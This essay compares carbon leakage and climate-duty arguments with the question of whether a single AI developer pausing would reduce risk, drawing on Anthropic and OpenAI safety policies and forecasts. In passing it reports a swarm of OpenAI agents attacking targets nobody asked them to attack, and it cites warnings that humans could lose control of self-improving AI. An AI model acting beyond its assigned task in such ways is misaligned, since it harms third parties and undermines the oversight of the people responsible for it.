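The conflict with the Australian ruling is deeper because the two courts put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Preston expected the mining company to show that another mine would replace its own, while the Hague judges expected Milieudefensie to show that others would not take over Shell's sales. Having to prove what would have happened otherwise puts a side at a serious disadvantage.

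The difference partly reflects what each court had to decide. Preston was deciding whether to permit a new mine, while Dutch civil law required Milieudefensie to show that it had something to gain from an order. But if every supplier can defeat a claim by arguing that another would replace its supply, suppliers can cause harm together while no court restrains any of them. The Dutch Supreme Court had a similar worry when it rejected the excuse that other countries were not doing their part. Preston was discussing a hypothetical substitute mine, though, and his reasoning is less persuasive when a company's competitor already has spare coal to sell.

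Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026) reports that the case against Shell was still before the Dutch Supreme Court in October 2026. The Paris Judicial Court (2026) ruled in June on a similar case against the oil company TotalEnergies. French law requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. The judges found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete because its assessment of climate risks left out scope 3 emissions, as Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* explains. They gave the company six months to revise the plan, and TotalEnergies has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

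The Paris judges also refused to order any particular cut in production. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, the law requires companies to take reasonable measures but lets them choose which ones, subject to court review. A company can be required to plan for the harm its products cause even if nobody has shown how much a given production cut would reduce world emissions.

The International Court of Justice similarly distinguished breach of duty from liability for compensation in a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. It found that a country may break international law by failing to take appropriate action against emissions, including when it licenses or subsidises fossil fuel production. Each country can be responsible for its own conduct even though many contribute to the harm. But a country that seeks compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between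 the wrongful conduct and its losses. An exporter could therefore be in breach of its duty and still contest a claim for compensation by arguing that its customers would have burned coal from elsewhere.

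## What does a country owe when others do not do their share?

The Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands could not excuse itself by pointing to countries that were not doing their part. A country may accept that and still ask how much it has to do. Suppose ten equal countries must together cut 100 units of emissions to prevent serious harm, so a fair share is 10 units each. Six countries are willing to act and the other four do nothing, a situation philosophers call partial compliance. Each of the six could cut less than 10, cut 10 and leave the total 40 units short, or cut about 16.7 to reach the full 100.

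Real countries are not equal, and they disagree about what a fair share is. The 1992 United Nations climate convention gives them "common but differentiated responsibilities". *EU's CBAM vs. the Paris Agreement* (2023), a guest post on a trade-law blog, points out that neither the convention nor the Paris Agreement defines the phrase. The convention comes closest to a definition when it says that developed countries "should take the lead". The example sets this dispute aside by assuming everyone agrees on 10.

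### The case for cutting less than 10

Many governments have acted as if other countries' inaction reduced their own duty. Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5% between 2000 and 2020 whatever others did, by up to 15% under a modest global agreement, and by 25% under an ambitious one. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, judged the unconditional 5% target to be far below Australia's fair share.

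One argument for such conditions is that a country that cuts alone is at an unfair disadvantage. The philosopher David Miller and others reply that if this disadvantage excuses the six from cutting 16.7 units, it also excuses them from cutting 10, since they would still be worse off than the four that cut nothing. This reply works against someone who accepts a duty to cut 10 but refuses to do more, but a government that denies owing even 10 can agree that the disadvantage excuses it from both. The better answer to that government is that cutting less shifts the burden to the victims of climate change, who are not responsible for the four countries' failure either.

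Henry Shue, another philosopher, adds that governments often claim to be refusing to do more than their fair share until others do theirs, when they are refusing to do even their own share.

Withholding cuts can also be a tactic. If the six make their cuts conditional, the four may realise that they cannot enjoy a safer climate without contributing. Schwenkenbecher accepts that refusing to contribute can be right when it brings about fair cooperation, but doubts that it would do so here. Refusals can also spread, because no country wants to be the one that others exploit. The tactic depends on governments responding to each other's efforts, and Aklin and Mildenberger found little evidence that they do.

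The last argument is that acting is futile when others do not do their share. Schwenkenbecher imagines three people facing a wardrobe that takes four to lift. If someone is trapped under it, the three must try to help in some other way, but they have no duty to lift their corners. Similarly, if total cuts below 100 did nothing to reduce the harm in the ten-country example, six countries cutting 10 each would achieve nothing. They would have to choose between cutting 16.7 each and cutting nothing. But less warming generally does less damage, so a total cut of 60 is still worth making.

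### The case for stopping at 10

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy treats helping others as a joint project and argues that one person's share of it should not grow because someone else shirks. His principle does not require anyone to end up worse off than they would be if everyone complied, but within that limit they must do as much good as they can. If the six pay the same for each unit as they would under full compliance, they owe 10 each.

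In one example, two children are drowning in a shallow pond, and two adults could each save one. Murphy accepts that, under his principle, if one adult refuses, the other has no duty to save both children. He thinks people are appalled by a rescuer who leaves the second child because it shows a terrible character, and that they mistake this for a breach of duty. Most people would find it easier to give up the principle than to accept this conclusion.

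Schwenkenbecher also replies that Murphy's principle suits persistent problems better than emergencies, and that climate change was an emergency because countries had until 2020 to close the gap between their promises and a 2°C path. That deadline has passed and the problem remains, so climate change now looks more like a persistent problem.

Her other reply is that cutting emissions is a duty not to harm people, which many consider stricter than a duty to help them. This is a good reason for each of the six to cut its own 10 units, but making up for the 40 units that the other four did not cut looks more like helping. But the six probably still emit something after their cuts. Their fair shares were based on all ten countries cutting. Because four did not, the six's remaining emissions may do more damage than anyone allowed for, and the duty not to harm could then require further cuts.

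Miller objects to taking up the slack on grounds of responsibility. He argues that if the six owed the missing 40 units as a matter of justice, the four could shift their duties onto the six simply by neglecting those duties. The six would then count as just only if they did the four's work as well as their own. Miller still thinks that wealthy countries have strong humanitarian reasons to do more, but he denies that anyone may force them to. On his view, other countries could put pressure on the four, but not on one of the six that stopped at its own 10 units.

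### The case for 16.7

Anja Karnein (2014) replies that what a country owes to people in danger is separate from what it can demand of other countries. She argues that doing the share others have left undone can be a duty, even though it is unfair and the countries that failed to act remain responsible. In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) agree that this is unfair, but argue that dangerous climate change violates human rights and that this gives willing countries a reason to do more.

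In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska disagrees with Miller about enforcement. She defends a "responsive view", on which a duty to take up the slack can be enforceable. She and others developed this view for the protection of refugees, who cannot wait for the countries that turn them away to change their minds.

Under these arguments, taking up the slack is still unfair. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) blames the unfairness on the defectors rather than on the moral principle that requires others to do more. The four countries wrong the people they should have protected, and they also wrong the six by dumping their burden on them. This also weakens Miller's objection, because the four still have their duty when somebody else does the work.

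A defector might reply that its own choice made no difference to the six. Suppose that each of the six can cut at most 13 units, for a total of 78. If one defector had also cut its 10, the total would have been 88, and the six would still have had to do all they could. Each of the four defectors can make this argument, although the six would have had less to do if all four had joined. Finley considers a similar case with drowning children and concludes that each defector shares the blame, because its failure and the others' similar failures are together enough to impose the extra burden.

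The six might recover some of the cost later. Schwenkenbecher suggests that countries that do more now could cut emissions more slowly in future or receive compensation from the defectors. She does not make the duty depend on this, though a country that expects no compensation may only be able to afford smaller cuts.

None of these arguments shows that each of the six countries must cut exactly 16.7. Finley deliberately leaves open how much slack a country must take up, and Schwenkenbecher limits the duty to what each country can do. If one of the six refused to go beyond 10, the other five would have to cut 18 each. If eight of the ten countries did nothing, the other two would have to cut 50 each. The arguments support a duty to cut more than 10, up to the point where the burden becomes unreasonable.

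### Other ways to deal with the missing 40 units

Simon Caney points out that if some countries do not do their share, either the victims get less protection than they are owed or someone else carries more than a fair burden. Caney (2016) lists six possible responses in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, and doing more is only one of them.

| Response | What it could mean in the example |
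|---|---|
| Accept a less ambitious target | The world settles for a cut of 60. |
| Reallocate responsibilities | The six cut 16.7 each. |
| Let climate policy harm third parties | Countries build hydroelectric dams that displace local people. |
| Let victims impose costs on defectors | Threatened countries take steps against the four that would normally be wrong. |
| Compromise other moral ideals | Countries flood a valley of great natural value to generate power. |
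| Change the incentives | The six make clean energy so cheap that the four want to use it. |

Caney argues that no single response is right for every country. He thinks a country that has more than it is entitled to should do more than a country that has less, and that it makes no sense to ask the same of Bangladesh as of Germany. If two of the six willing countries were poor and could cut only 10 units each, the other four would have to cut 20 each. Caney also wants countries to consider what they are able to change. He thinks developing and sharing clean energy may be the most urgent task, because poorer countries need more energy and the world can emit only a limited amount.

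The list is also useful for AI, because a company that has stopped training new models cannot stop any further on a rival's behalf. If it has a duty to take up the slack, it has to do so in another way, for example by changing its rivals' incentives.

### The fairness of going first

So far, the six have been willing to act, and the only question has been how much they owe. Maltais, in *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, thinks the real problem is that hardly any country does what justice requires, because conditions for cooperation are so poor. He argues that economically powerful countries should improve these conditions by showing that people can remain prosperous while emissions fall quickly, even if others are unlikely to follow for some time.

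Cutting emissions before others do could be expensive. Maltais cites a modelling study in which the mostly rich members of the OECD begin cutting emissions in 2012, Brazil, Russia, India and China join in 2031, and everyone else joins in 2051. The OECD countries' costs in 2016 are about $200 billion, compared with $100 billion if the whole world had started together. By 2051, they pay just under $800 billion instead of $500 billion. Maltais warns that this scenario does not really represent countries that lead in the hope of improving cooperation, but he thinks it indicates how large the extra costs can be.

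He denies that these extra burdens are slack. A country can ask what tax rate is fair, and also who should do the work of setting up the tax system. Similarly, making global cooperation possible is a separate task with its own fair shares. Suppose that making clean technology affordable takes as much effort as cutting 12 units, and three of the ten countries are best placed to do it. Each of the three owes 4 units of effort for that task, as well as its 10-unit cut. It does more than the other countries, but no more than its fair share of the two tasks.

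Maltais assigns the task to countries that caused more of the problem, benefited more from past emissions or are better able to act. Highly developed members of the G20, a group of major economies, rank highest on all three.

An opponent could object that this is still taking up slack, because the task would not exist if every country complied. Maltais replies that the same is true of many political institutions. People could often provide public goods without these institutions if everyone behaved well, but few conclude that law-abiding citizens have no duty to support them. This is a good answer to the claim that going first is always unfair, but it does not address what happens if one of the three leaders refuses to lead. The other two then face the original question about slack, which Maltais sets aside.

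His argument also depends on leadership having some chance of working. The fall in solar panel prices after Germany subsidised demand is the best evidence that it can.

### When part of the cut leaks

The missing 40 units in the example are replacement, not leakage. Suppose the six countries' cuts have a leakage rate of 20%. If the six cut 60 units, the four emit 12 more than they otherwise would, and the world total falls by 48. The table shows what the six would have to do to make up for the missing cuts, the leakage or both.

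| What the six do | Cut at home by each | Total cut at home | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut their fair share | 10 | 60 | 48 |
| Also make up for leakage | 12.5 | 75 | 60 |
| Take up the slack but ignore leakage | 16.7 | 100 | 80 |
| Take up the slack and make up for leakage | 20.8 | 125 | 100 |

At a leakage rate of 50%, each country in the last row would have to cut 33.3 units. At 100%, no cut of this kind would be enough.

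If all ten countries kept to fixed limits, the problem would not arise, because no country's emissions could exceed its limit. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, calls a climate regime "closed" if it sets a legally binding ceiling on world emissions. Emissions can still move between countries under a closed regime, but the total cannot exceed the ceiling. She finds that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both have some features of open regimes, so neither fully contains leakage.

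Leakage is therefore partly another result of noncompliance, and under Murphy's limit the six do not have to make up for it. They may even be allowed to cut less than 10 units each, because the limit is on sacrifice, and each unit costs more when companies lose customers to countries without climate policy. If a unit would cost $1 billion under full compliance but costs $1.25 billion when four countries defect, a country reaches its $10 billion limit after cutting 8 units.

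But Murphy also requires people to do as much good as they can within the limit, so a country must consider leakage as well as the units it cuts at home. Suppose it can spend its $10 billion on a 10-unit cut that leaks at 65% or on a 6-unit cut that leaks at 20%. The larger cut lowers the world total by 3.5 units and the smaller one by 4.8, so the country should choose the smaller one.

Some argue that a country has a duty to take up the slack, as long as the cost is reasonable. Leakage makes each extra cut in emissions achieve less, so the country would reach that limit sooner. Even if leakage made cutting emissions futile, the country could still turn to other responses on Caney's list.

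Maltais worries about leakage for a different reason. A leading country is trying to show that deep emission cuts are compatible with prosperity. If its steelworks close and the jobs go abroad, other governments may conclude that the two are incompatible, even if most of the reduction in emissions remains. The spread of clean technology would help his case.

### Who is responsible for leaked emissions?

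A country can count the emissions produced on its territory (production accounting) or those caused by making what its people consume (consumption accounting). Suppose Country A closes a steelworks that emitted 10 units making steel for domestic use, then imports the same amount of steel from Country B, where making it emits 6 units. Under production accounting, A's emissions fall by 10 and B's rise by 6. Under consumption accounting, the 6 units count toward A's total, so A's emissions fall by only 4, which equals the fall in world emissions. A therefore gets no credit for emissions it has merely moved to B.

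Consumption accounting doesn't deal with every kind of leakage, however. If A burns less oil and the price falls, people in B may drive more, and both methods assign the extra emissions to B. If the steelworks in A was making steel for a third country, C, which now buys from B instead, consumption accounting credits C with the 4-unit fall, although C has only changed its supplier, and gives A no credit for closing the plant.

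Imported emissions also differ from leaked emissions, because A might have bought some of the steel from B anyway. Pirlot defines leakage by where the additional emissions occur, regardless of who consumes the goods.

A consumption-based policy can leak too. If country A taxes the carbon in everything it buys, foreign producers can sell their dirtiest steel to other countries. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Jakob, Marschinski and Hübler, 2013) analyses leakage under both production-based and consumption-based policies.

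B is the obvious country to blame for leaked emissions, because it emits them, its government could regulate the steelworks, and it earns money from the sales. This argument is convincing if B is one of the four countries that ignore their duty, but less so if B is poor and still within its fair share of emissions, because B is then doing nothing wrong by making more steel. In that case A bears more of the responsibility, especially if it goes on using as much steel as before.

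A also caused the leakage, but causing something is different from being to blame for it. Finley distinguishes expecting something as a prediction about what others will do from expecting it as a standard they ought to meet. A can hold B to the standard of limiting its emissions while predicting that B will not meet it. If B then fails to meet its duty, B is to blame for the leaked emissions.

A should still use the prediction when it decides how to cut. If A closed its steelworks knowing that production would move to B, when it could have cleaned up the plant for about the same cost, it chose badly. Emission accounts have to add up to the world total, but blame doesn't have to be divided that way, so B can be fully to blame for emissions it should have prevented and A can still be at fault for choosing a cut it knew would leak.

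## Why do AI developers say that pausing alone would not help?

Anthropic used to promise that it would hold back a model it could not make safe, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on. Most versions of this argument do not require rivals to speed up, so they are not warnings about leakage, though they sound similar.

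### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic calls its voluntary safety rules a Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force from 2023, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. One covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

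The lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system be able to argue convincingly that attackers could not do much more harm by stealing it, even with the backing of a leading state. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects but does not promise that they will meet this standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues, in almost the same words as the February version, that the risk of catastrophe depends on what many developers do. If one paused to improve its safety measures while others moved forward without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

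In Anthropic's account, the rivals "moved forward". Anthropic does not claim that they would move faster than they had planned, so its argument is about rivals replacing the developer that pauses.

An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that mark a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

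Anthropic promises that if it has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic makes a different promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that case for its own. It would then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay its models until it did.

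The last promise is weaker and covers individual safety measures. If a competitor adopts a measure significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

None of these promises covers a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and it revised the policy in April to make clear that it may do so, but the decision is left to the company. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

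The value of the promise to delay depends on the size of the lead. In the earlier example, Company A was six months ahead of Company B, so it could wait up to six months without being overtaken. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay (CA23, 2026), argues that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. With a lead that short, Anthropic could delay only briefly before being overtaken.

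The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

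This is also an argument from replacement. Once a rival has made a danger available to everyone, OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce it, much as Tom could no longer save Robinson once others had shovelled enough waste into the lake. However, OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to act.

### Slowing down without stopping

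Anthropic did not conclude that AI development should continue at full speed. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research institute, published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. By then, AI was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. Favaro and Clark warned that humans might lose control of systems that could build their successors entirely by themselves.

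They wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or stop it for a while. As Dace summarises their argument in *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, if one developer paused with no way to verify what others were doing, the least cautious developers could take the lead. Scientific American reported that Anthropic would spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

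Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed slowing the rate at which models improve, though not halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

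Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. That step is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers more time without giving up their commercial position or the American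 lead.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Only one of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, concerns rivals. His other reasons are that AI has great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely. Both count against a pause even if everyone joins it. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

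Anthropic nevertheless took some small steps alone. It delayed one run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. It also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Amodei proposed that the law initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period kept up throughout the transition would delay the first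 milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

The six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He notes that the company's research would continue during the delay. Much of the delay's effect could therefore be lost even if rivals did not respond, because the company would have stopped only one part of its work.

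Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

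### Spending a lead early or late

Suppose a careful company has six months before its nearest rival catches up. It could pause now or wait until its models are close to a dangerous capability. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends waiting if governments cannot agree on a global pause.

Alexander's Plan A is to work for a global pause, and his Plan C is for a world in which that fails. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take safety seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would use the time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and release a more advanced system just before less careful competitors could overtake them. He thinks a late pause is better because researchers could then study models on the brink of superintelligence and get help from them.

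Alexander uses "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whether or not others do, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI unilaterally. He objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues. He also thinks it would lower the chances of a global pause, according to a summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

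Plan C is an argument about how A should use the limited time before another developer takes its place. If B arrives in month 18 whatever A does, A has six months and must decide when to use them. But this assumes that A's speed has no effect on B's. Suppose A works faster to protect its lead and reaches the brink in month 9. If B learns from A's models and arrives in month 15, A still has six months for safety research at the brink, but B's less careful system arrives three months earlier. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

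Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues more broadly that Plan C amounts in practice to openly trying to win the race, because under both, the supposed good side should build powerful AI before anyone else. Alexander replied, as quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to arrange it. His reply shows that racing is not his aim, but Plan C still works better the further ahead the careful companies are, which gives them a reason to go faster until they stop.

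The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered that Alexander had attacked a weak version of pausing alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends limited or conditional pauses. In such a pause, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training.

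A short pause avoids most of the problem of replacement. If A is six months ahead of B and pauses for three, the capability first appears in month 15 instead of month 12, a delay as long as the pause, and A is still ahead. Replacement shortens the delay only when a pause lasts longer than A's lead. But pausing leaves A with a smaller lead to use later, which is what Alexander wants to avoid.

Irving also thinks a company can pause alone more easily than it can join a coordinated pause, because it can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition with other companies and countries. He doubts that a promise to pause only if others do is easier to obtain, though it may look safer, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. Companies tend not to do that.

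His own proposal has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide whether rivals have responded enough for the pause to continue. A company losing customers would be tempted to decide that they had not. But its rivals would at least have seen it pause, which is better evidence of its intentions than a conditional promise.

Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that one must choose between working for a global pause and preparing for a race. He grants that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, and that an extreme version of SURA could spoil that plan. But he thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even without a global pause.

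### Five claims in one argument

These texts combine several claims about what happens after one developer stops. The table separates them, using Company A's twelve-month pause.

| Claim | What happens when A pauses | Is it leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals continue anyway | B arrives in month 18, as planned | No, this is replacement |
| Rivals speed up | B arrives in month 16 because A paused | Yes, two months are lost |
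| A less careful developer leads | B arrives first, with weaker safeguards | Not in itself |
| The pausing developer loses influence | A has less money, fewer staff or less say over regulation | No, unless B gains something that speeds it up |
| A pause persuades others | B slows down and arrives in month 21 | Yes, but negative |

If a pause persuades nobody, there is no leakage from that source, and B simply keeps to its plans.

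Anthropic and Amodei mostly argue that if one company paused, its rivals would continue, a less careful developer would take the lead, and the pausing company would lose influence. They do not claim in these passages that a pause would make rivals go faster. If being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei concedes, a pause by the leader should slow the field down, at least to the extent that others learn from the leader or hurry to keep up with it. Whether rivals would also react in ways that speed them up enough to outweigh this is an empirical question.

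### Does it matter who leads?

When a cleaner steelworks closes, a dirtier competitor abroad emits more only if it makes more steel. Similarly, when a careful AI developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the careless one becomes more dangerous only if the careful one would have done something to make it safer.

Suppose developer A's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and developer B's has a 5% chance. If A leaves the field and B doesn't change what it does, only B's 5% remains. A's departure makes the world more dangerous only if A would have reduced B's risk by more than one percentage point. For example, if A's presence would have lowered B's risk to 3%, the combined risk would be about 4% with A and 5% without it.

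Amodei argues that a careful developer can make the total risk from AI lower than if that developer did not exist. It can publish safety methods that others adopt, build AI that defends against attacks, and push competitors to copy its precautions. He says this was the reason for founding Anthropic. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy, also thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

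But any risk that A adds by speeding B up counts in favor of pausing. A also doesn't lose all its influence as soon as it pauses. It can still publish safety research and use its existing models to help defend against attacks, at least until those models fall too far behind.

B might also become less careful because A has paused, for instance if B had maintained good safeguards only to compete with A for staff and customers. This would resemble leakage because it would be a response to the pause. But capability leakage measures only lost time, and B could take greater risks without reaching the same capability any sooner.

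### What the pausing company would lose

Anthropic warns that a careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, but this depends on how long the pause lasts and what the company stops doing. The company could keep selling its existing models. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues more cynically that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue while its competitors paused too. That argument assumes everyone pauses. If only one company did, its customers would leave for better models, but probably gradually.

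Irving's proposal to move staff to products would slow this loss, and moving others to alignment would increase safety research at first. Over a longer pause, the company might have less revenue to pay for that research, and its researchers would no longer have the newest models to study. Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing against a pause of years than against one of a few months.

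The loss of political influence is harder to judge. CA23 lists among the arguments in Anthropic's favour that commercial success helps it influence policy. But a company that gave up a lead for safety might have more credibility with governments, even if it had less money.

These effects count as leakage only if they change what rivals do. A's lost revenue, for example, shortens the delay only if it helps B move faster.

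### Would a pause persuade anyone?

Anthropic already relies on persuading its competitors. It declines to promise that it will follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, but the same policy lists setting an example as one way to promote them. Amodei calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

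A pause is less likely to spread by example than a safety practice, partly because a company can copy a safety test and still compete for the same customers. If it copies a pause, it gives up progress that its rivals may continue to make. Recruits and customers also reward safe practices more readily than they reward a company for having no new model. Similarly, Germany influenced other countries more by making solar panels cheap than it could have by using less electricity.

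The cost of a pause would also make it convincing, as with the expensive emission cuts in Brandt's models. An AI company that says its technology is dangerous but keeps building it gives competitors and governments reason to doubt the warning. If the company gave up revenue by stopping, the warning would be harder to dismiss as marketing. Lifland's proposal to show China that the United States is serious relies on the same reasoning.

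There is little direct evidence of how rivals would respond if one developer paused alone. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But agreeing with the essay did not commit them to act, and Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together, so their reactions do not show what either would do if Anthropic stopped first.

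Persuading competitors to pause matters most when a developer's lead is short. If B is one month behind A and keeps to its plans, a year-long pause by A delays the capability by one month. If the pause persuades B to stop for a year too, the delay is twelve months. A careful company with a small lead therefore has the most to gain from finding out whether others would follow, because it gains the least from pausing alone.

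## Which kinds of carbon leakage have a counterpart in AI?

A pause by one AI developer speeds up its rivals only if it gives them something they lack, such as customers, money, staff, chips or a reason to hurry. It slows them down if they were learning from the developer that paused. Most of these reactions resemble a channel of carbon leakage, but they usually take more steps to have an effect. A foreign steelworks that wins an order emits more as soon as it makes the steel, whereas an AI company that wins a customer at first gains only money.

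### How a rival's pace changes the delay

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. If the rival keeps its usual pace, it reaches the point where the leader stopped after three months and is three months past it when the pause ends. The most advanced AI is then three months behind where it would have been without the pause.

If the rival works 20% faster, it makes 7.2 months of progress in six months and gets 4.2 months beyond the leader's stopping point. The delay is 6 − 4.2, or 1.8 months. The rival's reaction removes 1.2 months of the 3-month delay, a capability leakage of 40%. If the rival instead works 10% slower because it has no leader to copy, the delay grows to 3.6 months and leakage is −20%.

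| Rival's pace during the pause | Rival's progress in six months | Delay at month six | Capability leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 20% faster | 7.2 months | 1.8 months | 40% |
| 50% faster | 9 months | None | 100% |
| 10% slower | 5.4 months | 3.6 months | −20% |
| Stops as well | None | 6 months | −100% |

As long as the rival passes the leader's stopping point before the pause ends, two formulas describe the result:

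delay = lead − (change in the rival's pace × length of the pause)

leakage rate = change in the rival's pace × (length of the pause ÷ lead)

Unless the rival slows down, the delay therefore cannot exceed the lead, whether the pause lasts six months or six years.

The leakage rate rises with the length of the pause and falls with the size of the lead. If the rival works 20% faster, a year-long pause by the same leader has a leakage rate of 80%. If the leader is only one month ahead, even a six-month pause has a rate of 120%, so it backfires. The harm is small, though, because the capability arrives only about six days earlier than it would have without the pause.

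Leakage also depends on how soon the rival reacts. If the rival needs three months to install extra chips and works 20% faster only after that, it gains 0.6 months instead of 1.2, and leakage is 20%.

### How far behind the rivals are

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by its lead over its closest competitor, and that lead may be close to zero. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on a general capability index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. If Anthropic had paused alone that month and OpenAI had kept to its plans, the frontier would have advanced almost on schedule. When a company has no lead, its pause causes no delay that leakage could reduce, so the leakage rate has no meaning, although a rival that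 sped up would still bring the capability forward.

If all the leading American companies paused together, their lead over the best open-weight models would matter more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind an open-weight model is by the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

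The gap appears to be larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a December test in which Kimi performed comparably to an Anthropic model from June, which suggested that the gap had roughly held.

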